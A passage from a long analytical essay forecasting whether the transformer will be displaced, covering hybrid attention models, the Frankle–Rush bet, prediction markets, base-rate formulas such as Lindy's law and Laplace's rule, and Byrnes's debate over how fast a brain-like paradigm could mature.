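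MiniMax thus ended up with a transformer that needs less computing power and has no fixed-size memory. Sun had written that with unlimited computing power nobody would bother with linear or sparse attention. If he is right, the rivals' advantage is that they need less computing power, and they would not be expected to produce the wide margin on a shared accuracy test that preceded every fast takeover in the record.

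### How many models use these layers?

Raschka keeps a gallery of model designs, most of them with published weights. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts 101 of them by the kinds of layer they contain, as of about the end of August 2026. Fifteen combine attention with linear-attention layers and six combine it with Mamba or xLSTM layers, for a total of 21 hybrids. The only model in the gallery without any attention is xLSTM 7B.

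The earliest of the 21 dates from September 2025, so the rise has been fast. But Raschka chooses which models to include and counts variants of one family separately. The list omits MiniMax-01, an earlier hybrid. The share reflects recent releases and is weak evidence of which models people use.

Models added later have similar designs. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) lists new models up to 17 October, and those whose attention it describes mix local with global attention, use sparse attention, or copy K3's hybrid.

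Nobody outside the companies can make such a count for the leading closed models. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformers. Google has confirmed this for Gemini 2.5, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design, so classifying it as a transformer is an informed guess. A closed model could contain many linear layers without anyone outside the company knowing. A model with no attention at all would be harder to keep secret, because the people who built it would have a remarkable result to talk about.

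### The bet between Frankle and Rush

In early 2022 Jonathan Frankle bet fellow researcher Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The code for their website, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), dates from 2 March of that year.

Rush gave his reasons in an interview that October, *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022). S4, a state-space model that Gu worked on before Mamba, had impressed him, and he wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically different. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had also concluded that nothing important had changed.

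He already expected to lose. He said that companies plan very large models years ahead and avoid risky changes, and that hardware makers build chips for whatever works now, which makes alternatives harder to try. He saw the bet as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. On that view, the transformer could win even if a better design existed.

Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle. *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question on the same subject, was posted by users will_aldred and elifland on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2024 the community's estimate was 72 percent for transformers, from 13 forecasters. Later copies of the page show 90 percent from 16 forecasters and then 98 percent from 19. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Is attention all you need?*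 stood at 56 percent in August 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, the latest price on record.

The gap between 98 and 64 percent is too wide to be explained by different views of the technology alone. Both groups are small, and a trader on Manifold gains little by tying up play money to correct a price. Ambiguity in the term "Transformer-like" probably contributes too. One trader asked whether hybrids such as Jamba count, and the page shows no ruling from Frankle or Rush. Another reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. According to that trader, Rush answered, roughly, that they count as transformers if the experts do.

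The effect of the definition is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary transformers lead on the day, a 28 percent chance that hybrids do, and a 2 percent chance for anything else. If hybrids have a 90 percent chance of counting as transformer-like, the probability that Frankle wins is

0.70 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.95

If they have only a 10 percent chance, it is 0.73. The same beliefs about AI can therefore support prices more than 20 points apart.

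Other prediction markets try to settle in advance how to judge whether the transformer has been displaced. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which was at 63 percent, requires self-attention at the model's core and allows a list of modifications. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts a result too close to call as a win for transformers, but a trader still had to ask whether Mamba is a transformer.

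It is arguable whether K3 is still a transformer. Three-quarters of its layers use linear attention, but it keeps standard attention for exact lookup. The rest of its design also comes from the transformer, a deep stack of layers that alternate between mixing tokens and processing each token separately. When Potts asked Rush whether any model with dot-product attention would lose him the bet, Rush said that he and Frankle would have to figure it out. He was equally unsure about a diffusion model built from transformer blocks.

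Frankle will probably still win. A rival without attention would have to take the lead within weeks, and no such model is close. The most awkward case would be a closed model that tops the benchmarks but whose maker won't disclose its architecture.

### Yann LeCun's prediction

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks took two decades to win decisively, made a broader prediction at Davos in January 2025. He expected a new paradigm of AI architectures within three to five years, and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. His wording resembles that of a 1995 bet against neural networks, which Vladimir Vapnik lost and LeCun had signed as a witness.

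LeCun could be right that a new paradigm will appear by January 2030 but wrong that it will displace language models, if most people go on using them. His prediction could also come true without the transformer being displaced. He wants systems that learn to predict what happens in the world in an abstract form, without reproducing every word or pixel, and the versions that his colleagues at Meta built for images and video were Vision Transformers trained in a new way. He and someone who took Frankle's position in another bet could therefore both be right at the same time.

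### Slow displacement or survival?

Hybrids can look like an early stage of displacement. Attention entered translation in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks and replaced them three years later. In speech recognition, neural networks first took over one component and left the hidden Markov model in place for several more years. Linear attention may be following the same path. No leading open model used it in 2023, but by July 2026 it made up three-quarters of the layers in the largest one. K3.1 Pro then removed full attention from the remaining layers.

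The other reading is that the transformer is absorbing its rivals, as it absorbed dozens of smaller improvements. Its users adopted the useful part of RetNet and Mamba and kept the rest of the transformer. Pure RetNet and Mamba models never won a large contest. Vision offers a precedent for this reading too, since hybrids of convolution and attention appeared in 2021 and neither technique has disappeared.

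The layer ratios so far suggest that attention will survive. Its share of the layers in hybrids has risen from one in eight in Jamba and MiniMax-01 to about one in four in K3, when it should be falling if attention were on its way out. Moonshot tried several ratios for Kimi Linear and got the best results with one in four. The phone-book problem is a reason to expect a minimum share, because some part of the model has to keep the exact entries. Sparse attention also keeps them, so the change in K3.1 Pro reduces the computation attention needs without replacing it.

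By the definition of displacement used for the earlier cases, the answer is even more clearly no. About a fifth of the models in Raschka's gallery were hybrids with fixed-memory layers, and one in a hundred had no attention. A large model without attention that matched the leading models and passed the phone-book test at a million tokens would be the first strong evidence of displacement.

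## What rates do the cases give when they are pooled?

A forecaster can draw three different numbers from the record: how often a superior paradigm arrives, how long it takes to become the majority approach after its decisive win, and how likely a particular candidate is to succeed. People often confuse them. For example, transformers took over translation in about a year, but that doesn't mean the next paradigm is a year away or is among the current candidates.

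### Takeover times

Eight of the displacements have both a decisive win and a majority date. All figures are in years.

| Change | Preparation lag | Takeover time | First working form to majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, rules to statistics | 8–13 | 2–7 | about 15 |
| Translation, rules to statistics | 15–17 | 0–2 | 13–19 |
| Parsing, rules to statistics | 7–10 | 2–5 | 9–15 |
| Vision to deep networks | 23 | 1–3 | 24–26 |
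| Speech to deep networks | about 21 | 2–3 | 23–24 |
| Translation to deep networks | 2–3 | about 1 | 3–4 |
| Translation to transformers | 0–1 | about 1 | 1–2 |
| Language understanding to transformers | about 2 | 1–2 | 3–4 |

For statistical translation, the total can be shorter than the preparation lag because most researchers on the task may already have been using statistical methods in 2003, two years before the decisive win. The table lists the takeover time in that case as zero.

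If we take the midpoint of each range, the median takeover time is 1.75 years and the longest is 4.5. The median preparation lag is 9.5 years, but the lags run from six months to 23 years. A forecaster can therefore predict a good deal about what happens next when a method has just won decisively, but very little when it has just been invented.

One doubtful date can change the mean a lot. If Candide's greater fluency in 1993 counts as the decisive win for statistical translation, that takeover took about 12 years. The mean then rises from 2.1 to 3.5 years, though the median rises only to 2.25.

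Takeovers have also become shorter. The three moves to statistics took 3 years on average, the three to deep networks 1.8, and the two to transformers 1.25. Perhaps the field now reacts faster because results spread quickly and researchers share benchmarks. But the later changes were also smaller, which could explain the trend too, and three averages are too few to separate the two explanations.

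The table leaves out unfinished takeovers. Statisticians call these cases censored because we know only that they will last at least as long as they have so far. If we count the Vision Transformer's early results in 2020 and TabPFN's in 2025 as decisive wins, the first takeover has lasted at least six years and the second at least one. Including both puts the median between 1.75 and 2.25 years, depending on how long TabPFN's takeover lasts. That is close to the median without them, but the Vision Transformer's takeover has already lasted longer than any in the table.

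### The substitution law

Takeover times show when a method passed 50 percent, but not how fast its share was rising. A standard formula for that comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, who reported that it fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) gives two of their cases, synthetic for natural rubber and plastic for leather. If f is the new technology's share at time t, then

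f/(1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))

where t₀ is the moment when the two are level and k sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old. On a logarithmic scale, as *Killer Technologies* (2019) explains, this ratio rises in a straight line.

The formula assumes that papers using the new method multiply faster than papers using the old one, and that the difference between the two growth rates stays at k. The ratio of new papers to old then grows exponentially at rate k. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives the same curve for products with a constant advantage. When the new method's share is 10 percent, the ratio is 1/9, and at 90 percent it is 9, which is 81 times as much. The rise from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k.

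Ustyuzhanin and colleagues collected data on the share of papers using each method, which allows a rough fit. In 2022, 47 percent of the language papers in their data used transformers and 7 percent used recurrent networks, a ratio of 6.7. In 2016 the figures were 0 and 43 percent. A ratio of zero has no logarithm, so the fit requires a guess about how small the transformers' true share was at the start.

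| Assumed starting point | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% | Level in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of papers in 2016 (the most that rounds to zero) | 1.06 | 4.1 | early 2020 |
| 1% of the two methods' papers in 2017 | 1.30 | 3.4 | mid-2020 |
| 5% of the two methods' papers in 2017 | 0.97 | 4.5 | early 2020 |

The guess matters little because the formula uses logarithms. A k of 1.06 means that the ratio of transformer papers to recurrent papers nearly tripled every year.

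The vision papers give a similar speed. If the share of deep convolutional networks in 2010 is treated as 0.5 percent instead of zero, k is about 0.99, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.5 years, and the crossing falls in the second half of 2014.

These fits estimate the speed of a takeover, but they don't test the law, because a straight line passes through any two points. They also describe whole fields, and part of a field can switch earlier. Translation researchers had mostly switched to transformers by 2018, two years before the fitted crossing for language research as a whole.

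Counting mentions instead of use would put the change later. In Ustyuzhanin and colleagues' count, the share of papers using recurrent networks peaked in 2016. Wang and colleagues found that the LSTM's influence in ACL papers began to decline only in 2019, partly because papers on its many variants kept mentioning the original. *Architectures of Meaning, A Systematic Corpus Analysis of NLP Systems* (2021) reports that mentions of LSTMs in papers describing language systems rose strongly from 2013 to 2019.

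The substitution law is much less useful while a change is under way. According to *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a forecaster needs data from beyond the midpoint of the curve to determine its time scale. If a new method has 1, 2 and 4 percent of papers in successive years, the law predicts a majority about four and a half years later. But a method whose share will level off at 20 percent could produce nearly the same three numbers.

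The old method may also improve when a rival threatens to replace it. *Killer Technologies* describes this pattern in industry, and convolutional networks followed it after 2020. When the old method improves, the advantage k shrinks, and a curve fitted to the early years predicts a takeover that doesn't happen.

### Alexander's use of Lindy's law

For the arrival of a new paradigm, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law, which takes its name from a New York delicatessen popular with comedians. In its simplest form, the law predicts that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a paradigm has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within t more years is

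t/(a + t)

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts from the transformer in 2017, so a is 9. The chance reaches 25 percent after three more years, since 3/12 is a quarter, and 50 percent after nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a is 16, and the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years and 50 percent after 16. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm a 25 percent chance of appearing within three to five years.

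Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how such a rule can follow from ignorance. Suppose a paradigm has a constant yearly risk k of ending, and every value of k from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely. (This k has nothing to do with the one in the substitution law.) Its chance of lasting t years is then the average of exp(−kt) over all those values:

(1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt) once Kt is large

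A paradigm that has already lasted a years therefore has a chance of about a/(a + t) of lasting another t years, which is Lindy's law.

A smaller example shows why the risk seems to fall. Suppose a paradigm's yearly risk of ending is fixed at either 5 or 30 percent, with equal probability. At first, the chance that it ends in the next year is 17.5 percent. It has a 63 percent chance of lasting nine years if its risk is 5 percent, but only a 4 percent chance if its risk is 30 percent. If it does last nine years, the lower risk is about 94 percent likely, and the chance that it ends in the next year is down to 6.5 percent, even though the paradigm itself hasn't changed. Lindy's law therefore doesn't imply that the transformer has become harder to displace since 2017.

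The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in a different way. He reasoned that something observed at a random moment in its life has an even chance of being in the first half. In 1969, he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and predicted that it would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Ord also describes two larger tests. In 1993, Gott gave 95 percent intervals for the remaining runs of 44 Broadway plays. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals. In the other test, about 94 percent of 313 world leaders left power within the intervals predicted for them.

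These successes are less impressive than they sound because the intervals are very wide. Gott's 95 percent interval for remaining lifetime runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For a nine-year-old paradigm, that is 12 weeks to 351 years.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that Gott's formula is justified only for things with no identifiable time scale. In 1999 Caves listed his colleagues' dogs, picked the six that were over ten years old, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. The formula gives each dog an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered Gott two-to-one odds. Gott declined. Caves would have won all six bets, because people know roughly how long dogs live.

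Ord also points out that if someone checks on dogs of all ages and always guesses that each will live as long again as it already has, they will guess too high as often as too low. But most of the guesses will be badly wrong, and anyone who has seen other dogs' lifespans can do better.

The record contains three completed reigns on a single task, measured from one majority date to the next. Statistical speech recognition lasted about 23 years, statistical translation 10 to 14, and recurrent translation about one. Transformers have led translation for eight years. Of the three earlier paradigms, two lasted longer than that, statistical speech recognition by about 15 years and statistical translation by two to six. Three cases can't establish a typical lifespan for machine-learning paradigms, but these reigns varied far more than dogs' lifespans do, so Caves's objection has less force here.

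A larger problem is choosing when to start the clock. Alexander's own list of landmarks offers several dates:

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% point | Median | Chance of an arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
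| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |

Alexander states that each row predicts an advance of the same size as its landmark. The table is consistent on that reading, since small advances come more often than large ones. But the ten-year chance can range from 14 to 83 percent, depending on how large an advance the reader thinks AGI needs.

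The list probably exaggerates how fast recent progress has been. Four of its six entries date from 2010 or later. Someone writing a similar list in 2050 might leave out step-by-step reasoning, just as Alexander leaves out most of what excited researchers in the 1980s.

A new paradigm may also go unrecognised for a while. If recognition takes two years, we know only that nothing had replaced the transformer by 2024, when it was seven years old. Lindy's law then gives a 22 percent (2/9) chance that the successor already exists, and its median arrival date is five years from now instead of nine.

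Alexander's conclusion also requires the advance to be the one AGI needs, but his formula gives the chance of any advance as large as the transformer. If only half of such advances would be enough for AGI, the chance that the first one arrives within three years and is suitable is about one in eight.

### Estimates from several arrivals

Lindy's law uses only the most recent arrival. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give a formula that uses all of them. If n paradigms have arrived in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

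1 − (T/(T + t))ⁿ

With n = 1 this is Lindy's law. Counting statistical methods around 1990, deep networks in 2012 and transformers in 2017 gives three arrivals in 36 years. The chance of another within ten years is

1 − (36/46)³ = 0.52

and the median wait is 9.4 years. Adding support vector machines and prompting makes five arrivals and raises the ten-year chance to 71 percent.

The formula treats arrivals as random events with an unknown average rate λ per year. It starts by giving every order of magnitude of λ equal weight. Each observed arrival multiplies the weight of a rate by λ, and T years of observation multiply it by exp(−λT). At a given rate, the chance of no arrival in the next t years is exp(−λt). Averaging that chance over the weights after n arrivals gives (T/(T + t))ⁿ.

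Sevilla and Erdil modified Laplace's rule of succession so that its result doesn't depend on the unit of time. After S successes in T trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). This works for coin tosses but not for periods of time, because nobody can say how long a "trial" lasts. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52 percent.

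The exponent depends on how the forecaster chose the period. If the period was chosen to start with an arrival, that arrival is no evidence about the rate, because the period was certain to include it. Sevilla and Erdil leave it out but add one imaginary arrival to make the formula work, which brings the exponent back to n. If the starting date was chosen for an independent reason, every real arrival counts, and the imaginary one raises the exponent to n + 1. Three arrivals since 1990 would then give a probability of 62 percent instead of 52.

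| Start of the period | Arrivals counted | Exponent | Chance of another within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | statistical methods, deep networks, transformers | 4 | 41% |
| 1986, nearer the first statistical win in speech | the same three | 3 | 49% |
| 1990 | statistical methods and deep networks only | 2 | 39% |
| 1990 | statistical methods, deep networks, transformers | 3 | 52% |
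| 1990 | these three, SVMs and prompting | 5 | 71% |
| 2012 | deep networks and transformers | 2 | 66% |
| 2017 | transformers | 1 | 53% |

Moving the starting date by a few years changes the estimate little, but changing what counts as an arrival can move it by 30 points. The row with only two arrivals is relevant to anyone who expects a successor to differ from deep learning as much as deep learning differed from earlier statistics.

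These figures are the chances that a new paradigm arrives, and displacement comes later. If displacement takes two years after arrival, it can happen within ten years only if the new paradigm arrives within eight. The chance of displacement within ten years is therefore 45 percent, compared with 52 percent for arrival.

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), a journalist's study, suggested that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end. According to an extract in JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, one researcher said that ideas compete heatedly in every decade and that the whole field occasionally then converges on one of them. Deep learning is still dominant seven years later, so a forecaster who used the study to predict its end would have been wrong so far. A forecaster who used it to predict a change of architecture would have been right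 within about a year, as transformers displaced recurrent networks.

### Is the rate rising?

All these formulas assume the underlying rate stays the same. The post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that improving technology should make a breakthrough more likely each year. Alexander agrees, and treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. He accepts that easy discoveries come first, but argues that fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon do part of the research.

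The number of people publishing at the main language-processing venues grew by about 8 percent a year between 1980 and 2022. If AI research as a whole has grown at that rate since 1990 and continues to do so, researchers will put in about 1.2 times as many years of work over the next ten years as they did over the last 36. If all that earlier work produced three arrivals, and the next is no harder to find, the chance of another within ten years is 91 percent by this rough calculation.

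This figure is too high if new paradigms are getting harder to find, which Alexander's argument implies. If the extra researchers only make up for the extra difficulty, the estimate returns to 52 percent. If difficulty rises faster than the number of researchers, the wait could be longer than Lindy's law suggests. Lindy's law therefore gives an upper bound on the wait only if, as Alexander assumes, AI keeps growing faster than its problems get harder.

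In 2011, statistical methods had been established for about 21 years, so Lindy's law implied a 1 in 22 chance that a new paradigm would arrive within a year. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, so the last big change came sooner than the age of statistical methods suggested, though a single test can't settle the question.

### The chances of a named candidate

Laplace's original rule is suitable for named candidates, because each one is a separate trial. Of the eight predicted replacements in the earlier count, six have a clear outcome and one of those, deep networks, displaced its incumbent. The rule gives

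(1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 25 percent

for the next candidate. With so few cases, the uncertainty is large. Starting from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely, as Laplace did, the true rate has a 90 percent chance of lying between 5 and 52 percent.

The Thousand Brains Project and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks date from 2024 and remain undecided. So does RetNet, which its inventors announced in 2023 as a successor to the transformer. Deep networks needed about six years from Bengio and LeCun's argument to displacement in vision and speech, so it would be unfair to count any of the three as a failure already. Leaving them out isn't neutral either, because quick failures and quick successes enter the count before slow ones. Trying both extremes shows how much they could matter:

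| Treatment of the cases | Successes | Chance for the next candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Decided cases only | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| All three undecided cases fail | 1 of 9 | 18% |
| All three undecided cases succeed | 4 of 9 | 45% |
| Decided cases, with two counted as absorbed and therefore successful | 3 of 6 | 50% |

Another method counts the years each candidate has had. Fifth Generation computers had ten years before the project ended, hierarchical temporal memory had 19, and deep networks needed six. If the others are counted up to 2026, the nine candidates have had about 117 years in total, with one displacement. The undecided candidates contribute only the two or three years they have lasted so far, so the method doesn't require guessing how they will end.

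One displacement in 117 candidate-years implies about an 8 percent chance for a given candidate over ten years. Sevilla and Erdil's correction raises this to 15 percent, which is lower than the 25 percent above mainly because it covers only ten years. The estimate also assumes that a candidate's chances stay the same, although a method with a recent win on a shared benchmark clearly has better prospects than one that has gone 20 years without a win.

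Laplace's rule probably starts too high, since it gives a candidate an even chance before any cases are seen. *Time for a Change*, a study of how innovations spread, suggests a much lower starting point, because society ignores the vast majority of inventions and even major innovations typically took 15 to 40 years to go from invention to first use. A forecaster who started at 10 percent, and gave that figure the weight of ten cases, would arrive at 2/16, or 12.5 percent, after the same six outcomes.

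The transformer can be likely to be replaced even if each candidate to replace it will probably fail. If five candidates each have an independent 15 percent chance of succeeding over ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 percent. An investor choosing between candidates should therefore be much more sceptical than a forecaster predicting only whether the transformer will be replaced.

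### Objections to pooling the cases

All the estimates rest on very few cases, and those cases are not independent. The eight takeovers belong to three families of methods. Within each family, the same people and hardware often helped produce several takeovers, so the effective number of observations may be closer to three than eight.

The takeover table also includes only challengers that succeeded, a problem Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. The takeover time of about two years therefore applies only to methods that won decisively. It is a poor estimate for a promising new method, which may never take over.

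Hindsight affects the definitions too. We call the transformer's 2017 translation results a decisive win partly because of what followed. If convolutional translators had come back the next year, those results might now look like a temporary lead, much as the Vision Transformer's do. A forecaster who applied these definitions in advance would therefore face more false alarms than the table suggests. One remedy is to write down beforehand what margin on which benchmark will count as a decisive win.

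These are good reasons to distrust the second digit of every percentage above. The estimates are still useful, because a forecaster who rejects them needs some other starting point, and an intuitive guess would rest on the same few cases without a stated method. Counting the arrivals in different ways gave chances between 39 and 71 percent that a new paradigm will arrive within ten years. Someone who puts that chance at 2 or 98 percent needs evidence specific to the present case that is strong enough to outweigh all of these counts. A claim that one particular candidate is 90 percent likely to succeed needs similar support, such as a large and repeated win over the best transformers.

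High confidence that no new paradigm will arrive is easier to justify over short periods. Three arrivals in 36 years imply only an 8 percent chance of another in the next 12 months, so a forecaster can reasonably be more than 90 percent sure that none will arrive in that time.

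## Do past displacements tell us about a successor to language models?

The pooled rates apply to a successor to language models only if it would arrive and spread much as earlier paradigms did. Steven Byrnes gives two reasons to doubt this. He uses the history of language models to argue, more cautiously, that a new paradigm could rise within about seven years. He also makes a bolder argument, in which he rejects the historical pattern and allows two years at most.

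### Seven years from obscurity

In an online debate in October 2025, a critic of short forecasts said a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied by citing the history of language models. In 2018 the approach amounted to a paper or two that few people took seriously, and the best AI systems couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. By 2025 companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into it, researchers had posted about 40,000 papers on it, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecast of this would have sounded absurd in 2018. Byrnes concluded that estimates of the chance of going from obscure papers to AGI in seven years should start somewhere near 50 percent, not below 10.

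He thinks a successor could rise even faster, because researchers now have far more computing power than they did in 2018, better software for large training runs, and many more experts in spreading a computation over thousands of chips.

The critic replied that language models still weren't AGI in 2025, so their seven years are a censored case. If they do reach AGI, the critic estimated that they will have taken nine to 14 years in total. If they don't, they can't show how long a successful route takes. This objection seems right. Language models show that abilities can improve enormously in seven years, but they aren't an example of a paradigm reaching AGI.

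The critic also cited a slower precedent, the 41 years from backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, which the critic dated to 2011. Starting with the network that read postcodes in 1989 would give 23 years. Byrnes agrees that the whole process, counted from the first obscure paper, takes much longer than seven years. He wants to time only the part after the last obscure paper, when the method becomes impressive enough for outsiders to notice, but nobody can identify that paper in advance.

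The critic also doubted that software built for deep learning would be much use to a paradigm outside it. Byrnes replied that some of it would carry over, since people already use JAX, a Google software library, for calculations unrelated to deep learning. The earlier displacements support both views. Teams that moved to transformers kept almost all their tools, while Lisp machines were little help to anyone who adopted statistics. This is a problem for Byrnes, who expects a successor very unlike today's models, because the more it differs from them, the less it can reuse apart from general-purpose computing power.

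### From seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that a new paradigm will look irrelevant to AGI until very late. He thinks that once it does something impressive, it will take between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of language models, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

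Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be roughly enough to train such a system to human level, using a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a brain performs in a lifetime, would cost $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

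No past displacement resembled this. Even in the fastest, it took about a year just for most researchers on one task to adopt a method that already worked.

Byrnes's case therefore depends on how he thinks the new system would learn. He sees the cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and the brain's design has to fit into a small genome. People have used that one design to farm, do science and build rockets. He infers that there is a relatively simple algorithm for general intelligence that nobody has found yet.

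Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating text. If a certain reply keeps following a certain context in the training text, the model learns to produce that reply. A person who hears a puzzling remark, by contrast, is more likely to say "huh?" than to repeat it. Imitation made language models useful early, because they could reproduce what people had already worked out, but Byrnes thinks it also limits how far they can go beyond existing knowledge.

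Without that shortcut, a brain-like system would have to work out language and everything else for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that kept such a system from reaching superintelligence would also keep it from doing useful intellectual work, so most of the research would be finished by the time it could compete with a language model.

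### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that weaker versions of a new paradigm normally come before the full version. Developers could combine these weaker versions with language models or train them partly by imitation, and would run them on the largest computers available. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

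He also questioned whether the last part of AlphaZero's improvement was as short as it seemed. By his estimate, each tenfold increase in training compute raised its skill by two to four standard deviations, as measured among human Go players. A skilled player might be two standard deviations above the median, and clearly superhuman play about 7.5. Going from skilled to clearly superhuman play would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute.

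For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. If that rate applied to the whole gap, closing it would take about 38,000 times as much compute. Scaling up from Byrnes's $13,000 run, that would cost about $500 million, which a large company could afford but a hobbyist couldn't. Better algorithms could reduce the cost, but finding them also takes time.

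Another commenter argued that natural selection improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might build something impressive with the first few and then spend years finding the rest. A third commenter answered that although steam engines developed gradually, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that an incomplete brain-like system could be useful in some ways without doing anything that language models can't.

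The historical record supports Greenblatt. Convolutional networks read cheques in the 1990s, two decades before they took over computer vision, and speech researchers built hybrids with small neural networks around 1990. But those early versions competed with weak incumbents. An early version of a successor would now have to outperform language models before many people paid attention. This could explain why nobody would notice the intermediate stage, but not why it would be short.

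### How much refinement did language models need?

Whether a new paradigm can mature with 30 person-years of work depends partly on how much room for improvement its first version leaves. On one view, researchers quickly get close to the best performance that their data and hardware allow. On the other, they must find a long series of improvements that together take thousands of person-years and produce a very large gain.

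Byrnes's 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines language models as a test case. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over eight years that would be 12 halvings, or a factor of about 4,000. Byrnes argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the transformer and good settings for it, have probably contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

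He relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that other published improvements explained less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the transformer. Their summary for a wider audience, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that growth in computing power may account for much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress.

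Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat cost $73, a reduction of about 600 times in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
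| Better training data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that his account could fit, and other combinations would fit equally well.

He thinks a brain-like successor would have even less left to refine. It wouldn't depend on a large body of text, so it couldn't gain a factor of 8 from better data. And if its training runs took little compute, researchers could try many more ideas in the same time.

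His estimate is not very stable. In the first version of the post, he estimated a gain of a factor of 3 to 5 beyond what came from the transformer and a later correction to the transformer's training settings. Four days later, after comments from readers, he raised it to 10. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques used in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and Gundlach confirmed that their study covered only work up to the first half of 2023. Another commenter pointed out that experiments on small models can miss improvements that matter mainly in large ones.

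*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gives far higher figures. It estimates that the compute needed to match an ability level others have already reached falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one summarises the data. Its author expected a factor of 20 for the coming year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. These figures don't directly contradict Byrnes, because a company catching up can use better data and can even train on the answers of the model it wants to match. But they suggest that the compute needed for a successor would fall very quickly once one laboratory had shown that it worked.

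Even if Byrnes's factor of 10 is right, it measures the size of the gain, not the work behind it. His count also leaves out changes he considers important, such as handling long inputs and training models to reason step by step. Language models needed all of this work to become what they are. The low figure therefore gives only modest support for a forecast of 30 person-years, and Byrnes himself doesn't regard the comparison as strong evidence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the role of scale-dependent algorithms as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much algorithms will improve in future.

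### How often does a technology jump?

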